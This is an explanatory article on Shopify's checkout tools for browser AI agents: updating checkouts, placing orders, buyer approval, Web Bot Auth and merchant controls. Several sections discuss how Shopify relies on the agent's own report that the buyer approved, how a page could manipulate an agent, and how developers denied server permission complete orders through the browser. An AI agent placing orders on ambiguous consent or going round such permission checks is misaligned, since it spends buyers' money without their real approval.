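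With Checkout MCP, the contact details can also include the buyer's consent to marketing emails and text messages. An October headline in Shopify's changelog lists this feature for Checkout MCP and Cart MCP but not for the browser tools, so an agent in the browser may not be able to sign a buyer up for a newsletter or opt them out of one.

### Why the agent cannot change the items

update_checkout ignores two parts of the checkout object: line_items and attribution. The attribution field records where the sale came from, such as the website or advertising campaign that sent the buyer to the store.

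The agent therefore cannot change what the buyer is buying at the checkout. If the buyer has one sweater in the checkout and decides to order two, an agent using Checkout MCP can send the new quantity in an update, but when an agent using Checkout WebMCP sends the same field, the quantity stays at one. The word "ignores" suggests that the call can otherwise succeed, so the agent should check the items in the reply before telling the buyer that anything has changed.

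To order the second sweater, the agent has to go back to the storefront. It calls navigate_to_storefront, refreshes the tool list, changes the cart with update_cart and returns with proceed_to_checkout. It should then call get_checkout, because a larger order may have different delivery options. If a store has no online storefront, its checkout does not offer navigate_to_storefront, and the buyer has to make the change.

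The agent can still change the price of the order. A discount code lowers it, and a new address can change the delivery charge and tax.

### What happens to details the agent leaves out

Shopify describes update_checkout as replacing details rather than adding to them. If the buyer has already entered the discount code WELCOME10 and the agent sends only FREESHIP, the agent should expect WELCOME10 to be removed. To use both codes, where the store allows it, the agent has to send both.

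In an example order from the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shirt and trousers go by post and the buyer collects a pair of shoes from a shop. Both delivery methods are in one list, so an agent that wants express shipping for the clothes should send the whole list, including the pickup. Otherwise, it may lose the buyer's arrangement for the shoes.

Shopify's guide and its tool list both say that the browser tool replaces the five groups, but neither explains whether a group that the agent leaves out entirely is cleared or kept. For the Checkout MCP tool of the same name, Shopify says that each request replaces the full checkout and that a field the agent omits "is removed from the checkout". With that tool, an agent that sent a new address without the buyer's email would delete the email.

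The browser tool cannot follow that rule completely, since it ignores line_items and leaving them out does not empty the order. The rule may well apply to the other groups, because both tools implement the same part of UCP. UCP's January example of a delivery update fits this reading, since the request also repeats the buyer's name and email.

The safest assumption is that leaving a group out deletes it, so the agent should call get_checkout, copy the current details, change what the buyer wants to change and send everything back. If the assumption is wrong, the extra details do no harm. The agent may need to leave some fields out, however, because Checkout MCP does not accept some fields that appear in its own replies, such as the display details of a payment method, and the browser tool may have similar limits.

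The copy also has to be up to date, or the agent could undo a correction the buyer has just typed. The storefront's update_cart tool prevents this by changing nothing and returning the current cart if the buyer has changed it since the agent last read it. Shopify's tool list mentions no such safeguard for update_checkout, so an agent should read the checkout immediately before each update.

### How the checkout checks an update

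An update runs in the buyer's session, and the checkout validates it with the same rules it already used for details entered on the page. If a store doesn't deliver to a country, an agent can't get around this by sending the address through a tool.

Accepted changes appear on the page, where the buyer can see the new address or delivery choice and correct a mistake. The reply includes the store's new totals and status, so the agent normally doesn't need to call get_checkout right after its own update.

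A call may succeed even when a value in it is rejected. In Checkout MCP, Shopify reports an invalid address in the messages list of an ordinary reply. It returns protocol errors only for requests it could not process, for example because the agent had made too many. A browser agent that looked only for an error object could therefore treat a rejected address as saved.

Stores can also alter a value before accepting it. In a UCP example, a buyer asks for 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners from a store that sells them by the kilogram. The store may convert the amount to 1.25 kg and add a warning, or it may reject the change and keep the order at the earlier 1.50 kg. An agent can't change quantities with update_checkout, but the example is a good reason to compare the returned details with the ones it sent.

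When the checkout rejects a value, the agent should not type it into the form instead, because Shopify tells developers not to work around a tool by operating the page's controls.

### An example with two delivery options

The people, identifiers and prices in the following example are invented, but the field names follow the documentation for UCP and Checkout MCP. A buyer without a Shop Pay login is ordering one item for $48.00, or 4800 cents. The checkout has no email, address, discount code or payment method yet, so the first update won't erase anything.

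An update in Checkout MCP has three parts: information about the agent, the checkout's identifier and a `checkout` object with the new details. The browser tools do not take the first two, so the example sends only the third. A real agent should confirm the exact form from the tool's input schema. Here, `updateTool` stands for the update_checkout tool that the agent has found in the page's tool list:

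```js
const checkout = {
  buyer: { email: "ana@example.com" },
  fulfillment: {
    methods: [{
      type: "shipping",
      line_item_ids: ["line_1"],
      destinations: [{
        first_name: "Ana",
        last_name: "Reyes",
        street_address: "18 Cedar Street",
        address_locality: "Springfield",
        address_region: "IL",
        postal_code: "6270",
        address_country: "US"
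      }]
    }]
  }
};

let reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  updateTool, JSON.stringify({ checkout })
);
```

The line_item_ids field identifies the items that this delivery method covers and does not change the order. The agent copies the identifiers from get_checkout.

The postcode has only four digits, and US postcodes have at least five. The store returns this, shortened here to the parts that matter:

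```json
{
  "status": "incomplete",
  "totals": [{ "type": "subtotal", "amount": 4800 }],
  "messages": [
    {
      "type": "error",
      "code": "address_invalid",
      "path": "$.fulfillment.methods[0].destinations[0].postal_code",
      "content": "Enter a valid postal code"
    }
  ]
}
```

The path leads to the postcode, so the agent asks the buyer for that alone. It should not guess the missing digit, because a wrong guess could be a real postcode somewhere else. The buyer answers 62701. The agent corrects the field and sends all the details again:

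```js
checkout.fulfillment.methods[0].destinations[0].postal_code = "62701";

reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  updateTool, JSON.stringify({ checkout })
);
```

Now the store can work out delivery and tax. Its reply, again shortened, has two delivery options, and the store has already selected the cheaper one:

```json
{
  "status": "requires_escalation",
  "fulfillment": {
    "methods": [{
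      "type": "shipping",
      "line_item_ids": ["line_1"],
      "groups": [{
        "id": "package_1",
        "selected_option_id": "standard",
        "options": [
          {
            "id": "standard",
            "title": "Standard",
            "totals": [{ "type": "total", "amount": 600 }]
          },
          {
            "id": "express",
            "title": "Express",
            "totals": [{ "type": "total", "amount": 1400 }]
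          }
        ]
      }]
    }]
  },
  "totals": [
    { "type": "subtotal", "amount": 4800 },
    { "type": "fulfillment", "amount": 600 },
    { "type": "tax", "amount": 384 },
    { "type": "total", "amount": 5784 }
  ]
}
```

The status is requires_escalation because this buyer still has to choose a payment method on the page. The agent can finish the delivery details first. It presents both options, and the buyer picks express. The agent adds that choice to the same details and makes a third call:

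```js
checkout.fulfillment.methods[0].groups = [
  { id: "package_1", selected_option_id: "express" }
];

reply = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  updateTool, JSON.stringify({ checkout })
);
```

The status is still requires_escalation, but the total rises from 5784 to 6584 cents, and the page shows the new delivery choice and price:

| | Standard | Express |
|---|---|---|
| Item | $48.00 | $48.00 |
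| Delivery | $6.00 | $14.00 |
| Tax | $3.84 | $3.84 |
| Total | $57.84 | $65.84 |

The code reuses one set of details to keep the example short, whereas a real agent should read the checkout again before each update.

The tax is the same in both columns because this example taxes only the item, but tax can also apply to shipping. In Shopify's own sample of an updated checkout, a sweater costs $89.00, shipping costs $5.00 and the tax is $7.52, which is exactly 8% of the sweater and shipping combined. When shipping is taxed, a more expensive delivery option also raises the tax, so the agent should select the option and read the store's total instead of adding the difference in delivery prices.

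The same sample has a total of $100.52, but its three lines add up to $101.52, presumably because of an error in the documentation. In a real purchase, an agent following UCP's draft rule on totals would have to stop at this mismatch and ask the buyer to review the order.

Shopify's *Complete checkout*, a tutorial for agents on a server, also begins with the address. That order makes sense in the browser too, because the delivery options depend on the address. If the buyer later changes the address, the agent should read the options again before it relies on an earlier choice.

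### Declared fields and the South Korean customs code

Some parcels need more than a name, an email and an address. South Korea requires a Personal Customs Clearance Code, which identifies a person to its customs service. The code consists of the letter P and 12 digits, according to *Customs Tax ID*, a help page from the online dress retailer Azazie. WorldShopping's *Required Information and Procedures by Destination Country* says that, as of January 2025, South Korean customs no longer accepts passport numbers in place of the code.

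This code is a declared field in a Shopify checkout. For a coat going to Seoul, for example, the agent gets the code from the buyer and sends it with update_checkout. If the agent already collected the code at the cart stage and the store accepted it, it carries over to the checkout.

People who fill in the checkout themselves see similar fields. Shopify's *Localized Fields API*, which lets apps in the checkout read them, gives Brazilian tax numbers and customs credentials as examples. Its list of fields is empty when a checkout needs none. These requirements vary by region, so an agent should check for declared fields again whenever the delivery country changes.

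A code can be in the right format and still be wrong. Azazie tells customers that the code must match the name and phone number they registered with, and that even small differences can delay a parcel. Shopify's guide describes no check against South Korean customs records, so an accepted code doesn't prove that the parcel will clear. If the buyer has entered a nickname or a work phone number, the agent can ask about it before the buyer places the order, after which the code is read-only.

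Merchants can install apps that add their own controls to the checkout page. The declared fields do not cover these controls, and the buyer has to operate them.

### Checkouts spread over three pages

Shopify's older three-page layout has one page for contact details and the address, one for delivery and one for payment. An agent using this layout needs to be able to move between the pages as well as fill them in.

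McSaveney reported on 16 October 2026 that the tools did not appear on three-page checkouts unless the buyer used Shop Pay. By 19 November, Shopify's guide listed navigate_checkout, a tool for moving between the steps, so Shopify probably extended the tools to these checkouts between mid-October and mid-November. The guide's list of checkouts without tools does not include three-page checkouts, but Shopify still limits navigate_checkout to "eligible" ones.

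navigate_checkout does not enter any details. An agent would typically send the email and address with update_checkout, call navigate_checkout to reach the delivery step, choose an option with another update and then move on to payment. If the buyer notices a wrong house number at the delivery step, the agent can go back and correct it. It is unclear whether update_checkout can also set details that belong to a different step from the one on screen, so an agent should check each reply before it moves on.

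Changing steps may also load a new page, in which case a null result does not mean the call failed. The agent should check with get_checkout before retrying, because a second navigate_checkout call could take the buyer one step too far.

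## How complete_checkout places the order

The complete_checkout tool submits the order that is open in the buyer's tab. The agent calls it after filling in the checkout with update_checkout. Shopify describes the tool in one line, as placing the order "after the buyer confirms it". It is hard for anyone other than the agent to know whether the buyer has confirmed.

### How the buyer pays

In the earlier example of the buyer with the $48.00 item and express delivery, the total is $65.84 and the checkout still needs a payment method. The agent cannot enter a new card number, which leaves two ways to pay, according to McSaveney.

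If the buyer has logged in to Shop Pay, the agent can use a card the buyer saved there. It selects the card through update_checkout and never needs its number.

In a guest checkout, the agent can fill in the billing address, but the buyer then chooses the payment method on the page. The order, the total and the order button are already on the screen, so pressing the button may be the quickest way to finish. The buyer can also return to the agent, which should read the checkout again and continue.

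A guest therefore has to complete at least part of the payment by hand, while a buyer with a saved card may only have to approve the order. Because neither buyer's card number enters a tool call, it also stays out of the agent's conversation and logs.

### From a ready checkout to an order

Shopify's documentation for the checkout tools, as McSaveney quotes it, requires the agent to present the "current order and total" and ask for permission before it places the order. If the buyer is paying with a saved card and the checkout is ready, the agent could list the item at $48.00, express delivery to 18 Cedar Street at $14.00, tax of $3.84, the total of $65.84 and the card it will use, then ask whether to place the order.

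The buyer's approval must be for the current order. If the buyer approves $65.84 and then switches to standard delivery, the agent should ask again, even though the price has fallen. It should also ask again if a discount ends before the buyer answers. An instruction from the start of the conversation, such as "buy it if it's under $70", does not count as approval because the buyer has not yet seen the order.

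Once the buyer agrees, the agent makes the call. In the code below, `completeTool` stands for the tool from the page's list and `input` for whatever its schema asks for. The three functions at the end stand for the agent's own code:

```js
const raw = await document.modelContext.executeTool(
  completeTool, JSON.stringify(input)
);
const result = raw === null ? null : JSON.parse(raw);

if (result?.status === "completed") {
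  tellBuyer(result.order);
} else if (result?.status === "requires_escalation") {
  handPageToBuyer(result.messages);
} else {
  await readCheckoutAgain();
}
```

In the first case, the store has accepted the order, and the agent can give the buyer the order number. In the second, the buyer needs to do something on the page.

The last branch covers all other outcomes: the store may still be processing the order, an item may have sold out, the call may have returned an error object, or the page may have navigated away before the tool returned a result. In each case, the agent should read the checkout before trying again, because the first call may have placed the order.

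### How Shopify learns that the buyer agreed

Shopify's guide and tool list give people who build agents a rule about the buyer's approval, but they don't describe a field for that approval or a check by Shopify or the browser that the buyer gave it. Some coverage of the launch said the agent reports the buyer's approval to Shopify. A developer can check whether complete_checkout takes such an input by reading its schema on a live checkout page. Even if it does, the agent would fill in the field, so Shopify would still be relying on the agent to report the approval accurately.

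Because complete_checkout runs in the buyer's session, a successful call shows that the order came from that session and that the checkout had everything it needed. Web Bot Auth can also show who sent the browser's requests. However, an agent that misunderstood the buyer would still pass these checks.

On the server route, Shopify additionally limits which developers can place orders. In *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, the team behind the gifting platform Gratos reported that it could create and update checkouts through Checkout MCP but got the error `checkout_completion_ineligible` when it tried to complete one. The team understood from the documentation that its API token needed permission to complete purchases. This permission belongs to the developer and does not prove that a particular buyer agreed to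 a particular order.

The browser could supply the missing check by asking the buyer to confirm. WebMCP has a hint for consequential actions, but it does not require the browser to do so, and in October Yoav Weiss still considered such a signal an open question.

Some agent makers add their own checks. OpenAI puts every call to a website's tools through a safety review and applies its standard rules for purchases, according to Search Engine Journal. That may stop ChatGPT from placing an order too early. But the review applies only to ChatGPT, so a buyer who uses another agent depends on whatever checks its maker has built.

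If Shopify has only the agent's word that the buyer approved, an agent that takes "looks good" as permission can place a real order, and the merchant will see nothing unusual. If the buyer later disputes the purchase, the best evidence would probably be the conversation with the agent, which the merchant doesn't have, though the agent's maker may. A confirmation box in the browser that the agent could not operate would prevent this mistake, and it would also give the merchant evidence if the browser passed the buyer's answer to the page. A click on the store's own order button is better evidence than the agent's word but weaker than the confirmation box, because a browser agent can simulate clicks.

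OpenAI documents a different process for shopping widgets inside ChatGPT. The widget opens a payment sheet with the amount and the available payment methods. When the buyer presses the pay button, ChatGPT calls a tool on the merchant's server, also named complete_checkout, and sends it a token for the chosen payment method. With Shopify's browser tool, the agent makes the call once it decides that the buyer has agreed.

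The draft Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is stricter than Shopify's wording. It requires the buyer to finalize a checkout manually "through a trusted UI" unless the checkout supports an extension called AP2 Mandates. AP2 is a payment authorization protocol that Google built with more than 60 organizations and handed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, in April 2026. According to Shero's *Guide to llms.txt and agents.md for eCommerce in 2027*, AP2 is meant to prove that a human approved the spending.

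Shopify's guide and tool list do not mention AP2 in connection with the browser tools. Without AP2, complete_checkout complies with the draft only if the rule covers a buyer who types "yes" to an agent, which then places the order. "Manually" more naturally means that the buyer performs the last step, and if so, complete_checkout goes further than the draft allows. One could still call the agent's chat window a trusted interface.

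### When the buyer has to act on the page

Some steps remain with the buyer even when the agent has the tools and the buyer's permission:

| Situation | What the buyer does | Why the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Shop Pay login | Logs in to reach saved addresses and cards | The login establishes who the buyer is |
| Guest payment | Chooses a payment method and enters its details | The tools do not accept a new card |
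| Bank challenge | Proves to the bank that the cardholder is making the payment | The bank wants an answer from the cardholder |
| Store review | Reads the order and approves it | The store needs the buyer's own authorization |
| Control added by an app | Uses the control on the page | The tools do not cover it |

The Shop Pay login usually comes early, because the saved addresses are useful for delivery as well as payment. Bank challenges tend to come last. With 3D Secure, the most common system for them, the bank may ask for a code or for approval in its app after the store submits the payment. An agent that has done everything correctly and called complete_checkout with the buyer's permission may therefore still have to ask the buyer for one more step. It should warn the buyer about this, especially if the buyer plans to leave it to work alone.

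Store reviews of orders are the least predictable. The Universal Commerce Protocol gives high-value orders and a buyer's first purchase as examples of what can trigger one, so a $66 order could go straight through for a returning customer but stop for a new one.

These reviews also partly solve the problem of relying on the agent's word, because the store asks the buyer directly. A cautious merchant might want a review for every order an agent places, but Shopify's guide doesn't describe a setting for that. Shopify's engineers expect tools to handle such requirements better than browser automation does. A tool can return the requirement as structured data, whereas an agent that clicks through the page has to infer from the screen that the next button is meant for the buyer.

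The handoff happens in the same tab, which is simple when the browser runs on the buyer's own computer. If the browser runs in a data centre, the agent's interface has to show it to the buyer and let them type into it. Otherwise the buyer can't answer the bank, and the order will stall.

### Shopify's robots.txt comment on a final review

In July 2025, fourteen months before it gave browser agents a tool for placing orders, Shopify added a comment to its stores' default robots.txt file, which specifies the pages crawlers may visit. The comment prohibited automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and any process that "completes payment without a final review step". Modern Retail found the comment at stores including Alo Yoga, Allbirds and Brooklinen, and reported the change on 14 July in *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025).

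A week later, Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) printed a longer version of the comment, which opened with "Checkouts are for humans" and told developers to use Shopify's official Checkout Kit. Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* quoted a slightly different phrase, "a final human review step". The extra word "human" makes little difference, because the comment's opening already said that checkouts are for humans.

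Ilya Grigorik of Shopify downplayed the change, writing on X that it neither added nor removed any rules for bots and was only a comment for "curious humans" that pointed to the Checkout Kit. This describes the file correctly, since crawlers skip comments. But Shopify stated in the comment what it did not permit, so developers had good reason to read it as policy. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that it was a note to developers who might try to build automated checkout on top of Shopify's merchants.

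It is unclear whether the robots.txt files still contain the comment in its 2025 form. Shopify's current rule for agents is in a different file, agents.md, which it began serving on every store in May 2026. Shero checked the copy at Allbirds on 1 December and listed "buyer authorization before any order" among its rules. According to the same file, browser agents can use the WebMCP tools.

An older copy of these instructions, SFMOMA Museum Store's *Agent Instructions*, states more plainly that "Checkout requires human approval" and forbids agents to complete a payment without the buyer's explicit consent. It lists UCP's April version as the latest, so it probably dates from between May and August 2026, before Shopify released the checkout tools.

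Shopify therefore still requires a person to approve the purchase, but it is more flexible about where they do so. In 2025 it sent developers to a kit that displayed Shopify's full checkout, where the buyer would see the order. With complete_checkout, the buyer can review the order in the agent's chat without looking at the page. Shopify's attitude to "buy-for-me" agents has changed more. The 2025 comment listed them as not permitted, while the museum store's file recommends a way for them to buy from any Shopify store.

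### Whether the final confirmation is worth the trouble

An order is harder to undo than anything else the agent does at the checkout. The agent can fix a wrong delivery option with another call, but if it orders the wrong size, the buyer may have to return the item and pay the postage. The confirmation is also the first time the buyer can judge the whole purchase, because tax and delivery charges depend on the address and delivery option. If a page has manipulated the agent, this is the buyer's last chance to notice before paying.

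However, a buyer who has to confirm the order has not fully delegated the purchase. Suppose a buyer asks an agent to order a sold-out jacket as soon as it returns. The shop restocks at three in the morning and the agent prepares the checkout within a minute, but the jacket sells out again before the buyer wakes up to confirm. The confirmation step has then removed the benefit of using an agent. It may also achieve little for routine purchases, since someone approving the tenth identical order of coffee filters is unlikely to read it closely.

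How much the confirmation slows a purchase therefore depends mostly on whether the buyer is there to answer. Shopify designed the browser tools for an agent that works alongside the buyer. A buyer who is present loses a few seconds and still avoids filling in the forms. A guest has to return to the page to pay anyway. For these purchases, the confirmation is worth keeping, and its main weakness is that Shopify cannot tell whether it happened.

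Shopify appears to offer another route that lets absent buyers give permission in advance. According to the museum store's file, agents that cannot get approval at the moment of payment should use the Shop skill, a set of instructions for buying through Shop Pay. *Direct Auth, Checkout, And Orders API*, which seems to be a third-party site's copy of Shopify's guide to this route, describes a setting in the buyer's Shop account that allows purchases without approval. Shop then issues a payment token with a budget.

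Permission that the buyer gives directly to Shop is in one respect more reliable than a confirmation in a chat, because the agent does not have to vouch for it. A budget can limit how much an agent spends by mistake, but it will not prevent an order for the wrong size or to an old address. This kind of permission suits repeat orders and scarce goods better than a first purchase from an unfamiliar store.

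Developers may not find this kind of payment easy to adopt. In October 2026, someone on Shopify's developer forum was still looking for the client ID needed for Shop Pay delegated payments. Shopify was also still building products around the buyer's approval. EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* reported on 18 October that Shop MCP lets agents prepare purchases while the buyer keeps control of the checkout. Buyers can use it without signing in, but must sign in to use their saved addresses and Shop Pay.

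## Which stores, checkouts and agents can use the tools

Shopify's checkout tools are available only for ordinary purchases from a single Shopify store, and only to agents in Chromium-based browsers. Availability depends more on the kind of checkout than on the store. For example, a coffee roaster's checkout normally has the tools when a café owner buys a bag of beans for home, but it has none when the café orders through a wholesale account.

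### Checkouts without tools

In its guide for agent developers, Shopify lists the checkouts that do not register the tools:

| Checkout | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Business-to-business | A company buys from the merchant, often at prices agreed in advance |
| Embedded | An app or chat window displays the checkout inside its own interface |
| Mobile kit | A phone app displays the checkout using Shopify's software kits |
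| Goods from another shop | The checkout includes items that belong to a different shop |
| Draft order | The merchant writes the order, for example after a phone call, and the buyer pays for it |
| Order edit | The merchant changes an existing order |
| Payment collection | The buyer pays money still owed on an order |

The guide gives no reasons, though some are easy to guess. In the last three cases, an order already exists, so the buyer has little to do except pay. An embedded checkout can already communicate with the app around it through the Embedded Checkout Protocol.

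An agent does not have to recognise any of these cases, because the page's tool list shows whether the checkout tools are there.

Shopify says a Hydrogen storefront has the storefront tools only if it runs the 2026-10 version and loads Shopify's scripts. An agent may therefore find a full set of tools at a headless shop's checkout but none in the shop itself. In that case, the buyer could fill the cart by hand and let the agent take over at checkout.

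### Controls that apps add

The buyer also has to operate any controls that a merchant's apps have added to the checkout, such as a gift message box or a delivery date calendar. This is probably because Shopify wrote the tools for details that many checkouts share, whereas each app's developer decides what its control does. Some of these controls are also consent boxes, which an agent should not tick.

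Agents on a server face the same limit. If an app's control needs the buyer, Checkout MCP returns the code `redirect_to_checkout_required`, and the agent has to send the buyer to the merchant's page.

An agent can easily miss an optional control. For example, if the buyer asked for a gift message and the message box comes from an app, the agent could place the order without the message. The agent should tell the buyer about the box before asking for approval.

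### Browsers and agents that support the tools

At the end of November, agents could still call WebMCP tools only in Chromium-based browsers, according to Shopify. These include Chrome, Edge, Opera and Samsung Internet, which together accounted for about 70% of browsing in New Zealand in September, according to StatCounter figures that McSaveney published. Safari had 24.3% and Firefox 3.6%. The tools reach fewer people than that 70% suggests, partly because Chrome on the iPhone normally runs on Apple's WebKit and most people do not yet shop with a browser agent.

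The agent must also know how to call the tools, and support varies:

| Agent | Where it works | Support for the checkout tools |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The browser in its desktop app | Calls WebMCP tools, under the name "Site tools" |
| Gemini's auto browse | Chrome, for paying subscribers in the United States and India as of mid-October | Likely, but unconfirmed |
| Microsoft's Copilot Checkout | A checkout embedded in Copilot | None, because embedded checkouts do not register the tools |
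| Meta's Muse | Launched in the United States | Has a partnership with Shopify for Shop Pay, but may use another route |

The evidence that an agent can use Shopify's tools is strongest for ChatGPT. Search Engine Journal described ChatGPT's Site tools feature in August, when Shopify had tools only on storefronts. The checkout tools use the same mechanism, so ChatGPT should be able to find them, although OpenAI's rules for purchases may stop it from placing an order. If a page has no suitable tool, ChatGPT may operate the page directly instead.

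McSaveney counts auto browse among the agents that would use Shopify's tools. That is plausible, since Google helps to write the WebMCP specification and runs the Chrome trial, but an agent can work in Chrome without calling a page's tools. Microsoft also works on the specification and makes a Chromium-based browser, but an agent in that browser may not call the tools either. A developer can check whether any agent uses them by giving it a test purchase and recording which tools it calls.

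### How Web Bot Auth identifies an agent

A browser sends its name with each request, but any program can send the same name. Web Bot Auth adds a signature that other programs cannot copy. It works like this:

1. The company that operates the agent creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its own site.
2. The agent's browser uses the private key to sign each request. It sends the signature along with a list of the parts of the request that the signature covers and the location of the key directory.
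3. The store's servers, or a security service in front of them, fetch the public key and check the signature.

The location goes in the Signature-Agent header. http.dev's *Signature-Agent* describes this header as unofficial. However, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, already supports Web Bot Auth on the sites it protects, including Shopify storefronts. If an impostor claims to be ChatGPT but lacks OpenAI's private key, the check fails. A valid signature identifies an agent's operator but does not show that the agent behaves well.

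In the changelog entry *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth*, Shopify announced stricter limits on how often bots and agents may request its store pages. The limits are strictest for those that do not sign their requests. An operator that needs more than the signed limit can apply for a higher one.

An agent that exceeds a limit gets error 429 ("too many requests"), and buyers can get it too. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *Aggressive bot detection with 429 errors AJAX Cart API*, rapid, repeated additions to a cart can trigger the error, and some people who use a VPN, which hides a computer's network address, face bot checks more often. According to the same reply, there was no complete solution for these false alarms.

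Shopify tells developers of browser agents to sign their requests, but this is much easier for an agent running in a data centre than for one on the buyer's computer. In a data centre, the operator controls the browser and can keep the private key on its own machines. An extension in the buyer's Chrome cannot safely contain the key, because anyone who installed the extension could extract it and sign as that agent. The extension would have to get signatures from the operator's server or send unsigned requests. It is unclear whether the checkout tools refuse agents that do not sign. Shopify says that the buyer's page, session and checkout state determine what each tool can do, which suggests that the tools do not require a signature.

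### Checkout WebMCP compared with Checkout MCP

The browser tools and the server tools give the agent different powers:

| | Checkout WebMCP | Checkout MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | In the buyer's browser | On the developer's server |
| Authentication | Web Bot Auth on the browser's requests | A token from Shopify, or signed requests |
| Which checkout it acts on | The one open in the tab | One that the agent creates and refers to by an identifier |
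| What it can change | Contact details, delivery, discount codes, declared fields and payment | All of these, plus the items and the record of where the sale came from |
| Cancelling | Not possible | Possible |
| Placing an order | After the buyer confirms | Only if Shopify has also approved the agent |

Shopify recommends the server route unless the agent already works in the buyer's browser. Suppose a buyer on an iPhone asks a chat app for a tent from one store and a stove from another. On a server, the agent can create both checkouts without opening a page, correct a quantity and cancel either checkout. If it is unsure whether a cart became a checkout, it can repeat the request and get the same unfinished checkout back. With the browser tools, the agent would need a Chromium browser with both checkouts open, and would have to return to the storefront to change a quantity.

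The server route is less useful to an agent already in the browser. The buyer's cart and login are in the tab, and a checkout created on the server would be a second checkout, separate from the page the buyer is viewing.

Agents that use the server route also need the buyer to be present to place an order. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* sorts server agents into tiers. Anonymous agents can search for products and build carts but cannot use the checkout tools. Agents that sign their requests can create and update checkouts but not complete them. Only agents with a token can get permission to place orders, and every call they make to a store has to include the buyer's current network address. Shopify says that calls from a scheduled job running with no buyer present, for example, will fail.

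### Why developers struggle to place orders from a server

In spring 2026, Shopify announced that developers no longer needed approval to build on its tools for agents and could use them for everything "from product search to checkout". Many developers then found that they could reach the checkout but not complete it.

In the forum thread *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, the developer Manil Uppal described a test on a real store. The agent created a cart and a checkout and added an address, and the status changed to `ready_for_complete`. The order came to $20.54, including shipping and tax. The agent had filled in everything correctly but lacked permission to place the order. When it called `complete_checkout` with a card token, it got the same `checkout_completion_ineligible` error as Gratos, along with an instruction to send the buyer to the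 merchant's page.

A Shopify employee explained in the thread that an agent needs two approvals. Shopify must give the developer's token permission to complete checkouts, and the merchant must have the agent's sales channel enabled. The agent gets the same error if either is missing. Shopify grants the permission case by case, with no public application or waiting list, and a merchant cannot enable the channel for an agent that Shopify has not accepted. The employee also warned that ready_for_complete describes only the data in the checkout, so this status does not mean that a server agent may place the order.

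Glance, an existing Shopify partner that runs a shopping agent on Android lock screens, got the same refusal with both a Shopify-issued card token and Google Pay. STAASH, a shopping app in India, had a further problem because two of its merchants took payments through Razorpay and Cashfree, which Shopify's server tools don't support. The employee acknowledged that Shopify's documentation mentions the permission but doesn't explain how to get it.

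Shopify's guide describes no comparable approval for the browser tools. A developer who cannot complete an order from a server may therefore be able to do so in the buyer's browser, even though Shopify recommends the server. CartAI, which sells checkout software for agents, wrote in the same thread that it was already completing Shopify orders through a browser and would prefer to switch to UCP. Shopify may have a good reason for the difference, because changes made in the browser appear on the buyer's own page, while a server agent can complete a purchase on a page the buyer never opens. But the difference also pushes developers towards using the browser, which Shopify presents as the exception.

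Shop MCP, which Shopify introduced in October, may ease the problem. Shopify's *Build shopping into your agent* now recommends that most agents start with it. Developers don't need an API key. If the buyer signs in with Shop, the agent can complete the checkout after the buyer confirms the total and chooses a payment method. A platform that wants to identify buyers only through its own accounts still has to use UCP directly and get Shopify's permission.

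### What merchants can control

Shopify switched on the checkout tools for merchants. In mid-October, McSaveney found nothing in the documentation about how merchants could turn them off, and the late November versions of the documentation still don't describe a way to do so.

Shopify says merchants with Hydrogen storefronts can turn off the storefront tools by setting the `webMcp` option to false. This probably does not affect the checkout tools, because the checkout registers its own. Shopify describes no equivalent setting for Liquid storefronts, which most of its merchants use.

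An off switch would let a merchant decide whether to help agents, though an agent without tools can still try to click through the page. A wine merchant, for instance, might want every buyer to read the delivery conditions on the page. The merchant could install a checkout app with a required control, which the agent would have to leave to the buyer, but every other customer would then have to use the control too.

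Merchants have more influence over how smoothly a purchase goes. McSaveney advises them to look at newsletter pop-ups, prize wheels and age checks, because an agent may ignore these or get stuck. Developers can turn on a WebMCP testing option in Chrome to see which tools a store registers.

On the server route, an agent's channel must be enabled for a merchant's shop before the agent can place orders there. Merchants have less formal control over agents running in buyers' own browsers, perhaps because Shopify treats such an agent as part of the buyer's visit.

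### Amazon, Meta's Muse and Walmart

Amazon took the opposite approach to Shopify a week before the checkout tools came out, blocking Meta's Muse assistant from its store on 21 September 2026 (late on the 20th in Seattle). Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely. Meta refused, Kitson (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. After the block, people who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised agent broke the store's conditions of use.

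Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. According to McSaveney, it complained that Meta had not told it Muse was coming, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to store customers' login details. Web Bot Auth could resolve the complaint about identification. Storing login details is more serious for buyers, because anyone who obtains them may be able to get into the account.

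On the same day, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, announced that Shopify was "partnering deeply with Muse" so that Muse could check out with Shop Pay on all Shopify stores. In *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, Goswami (2026) called the split the first sign of battle lines in online spending.

Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Amazon runs its own store, so an agent that compares stores could easily take a buyer away from it. Shopify benefits when an agent brings a buyer to any of its merchants, particularly if the buyer pays with Shop Pay. Bishop sees the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the shopping experience and the relationship with the customer. In Weiss's view, co-browsing lets Shopify's merchants keep that relationship.

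In early October, Walmart's site was blocking some AI agents, even though the company was a partner of Muse and wanted agents to shop at its store. The site stopped them at a button meant to verify that a visitor was human. McSaveney, citing a TechCrunch report, writes that a Walmart spokesperson said the blocks were unintentional. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of the TechCrunch report, attributes such failures to security systems that cannot reliably tell a buyer's agent from a malicious bot. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, adds that sites can also mistake agents for scrapers, which are programs that copy a site's content.

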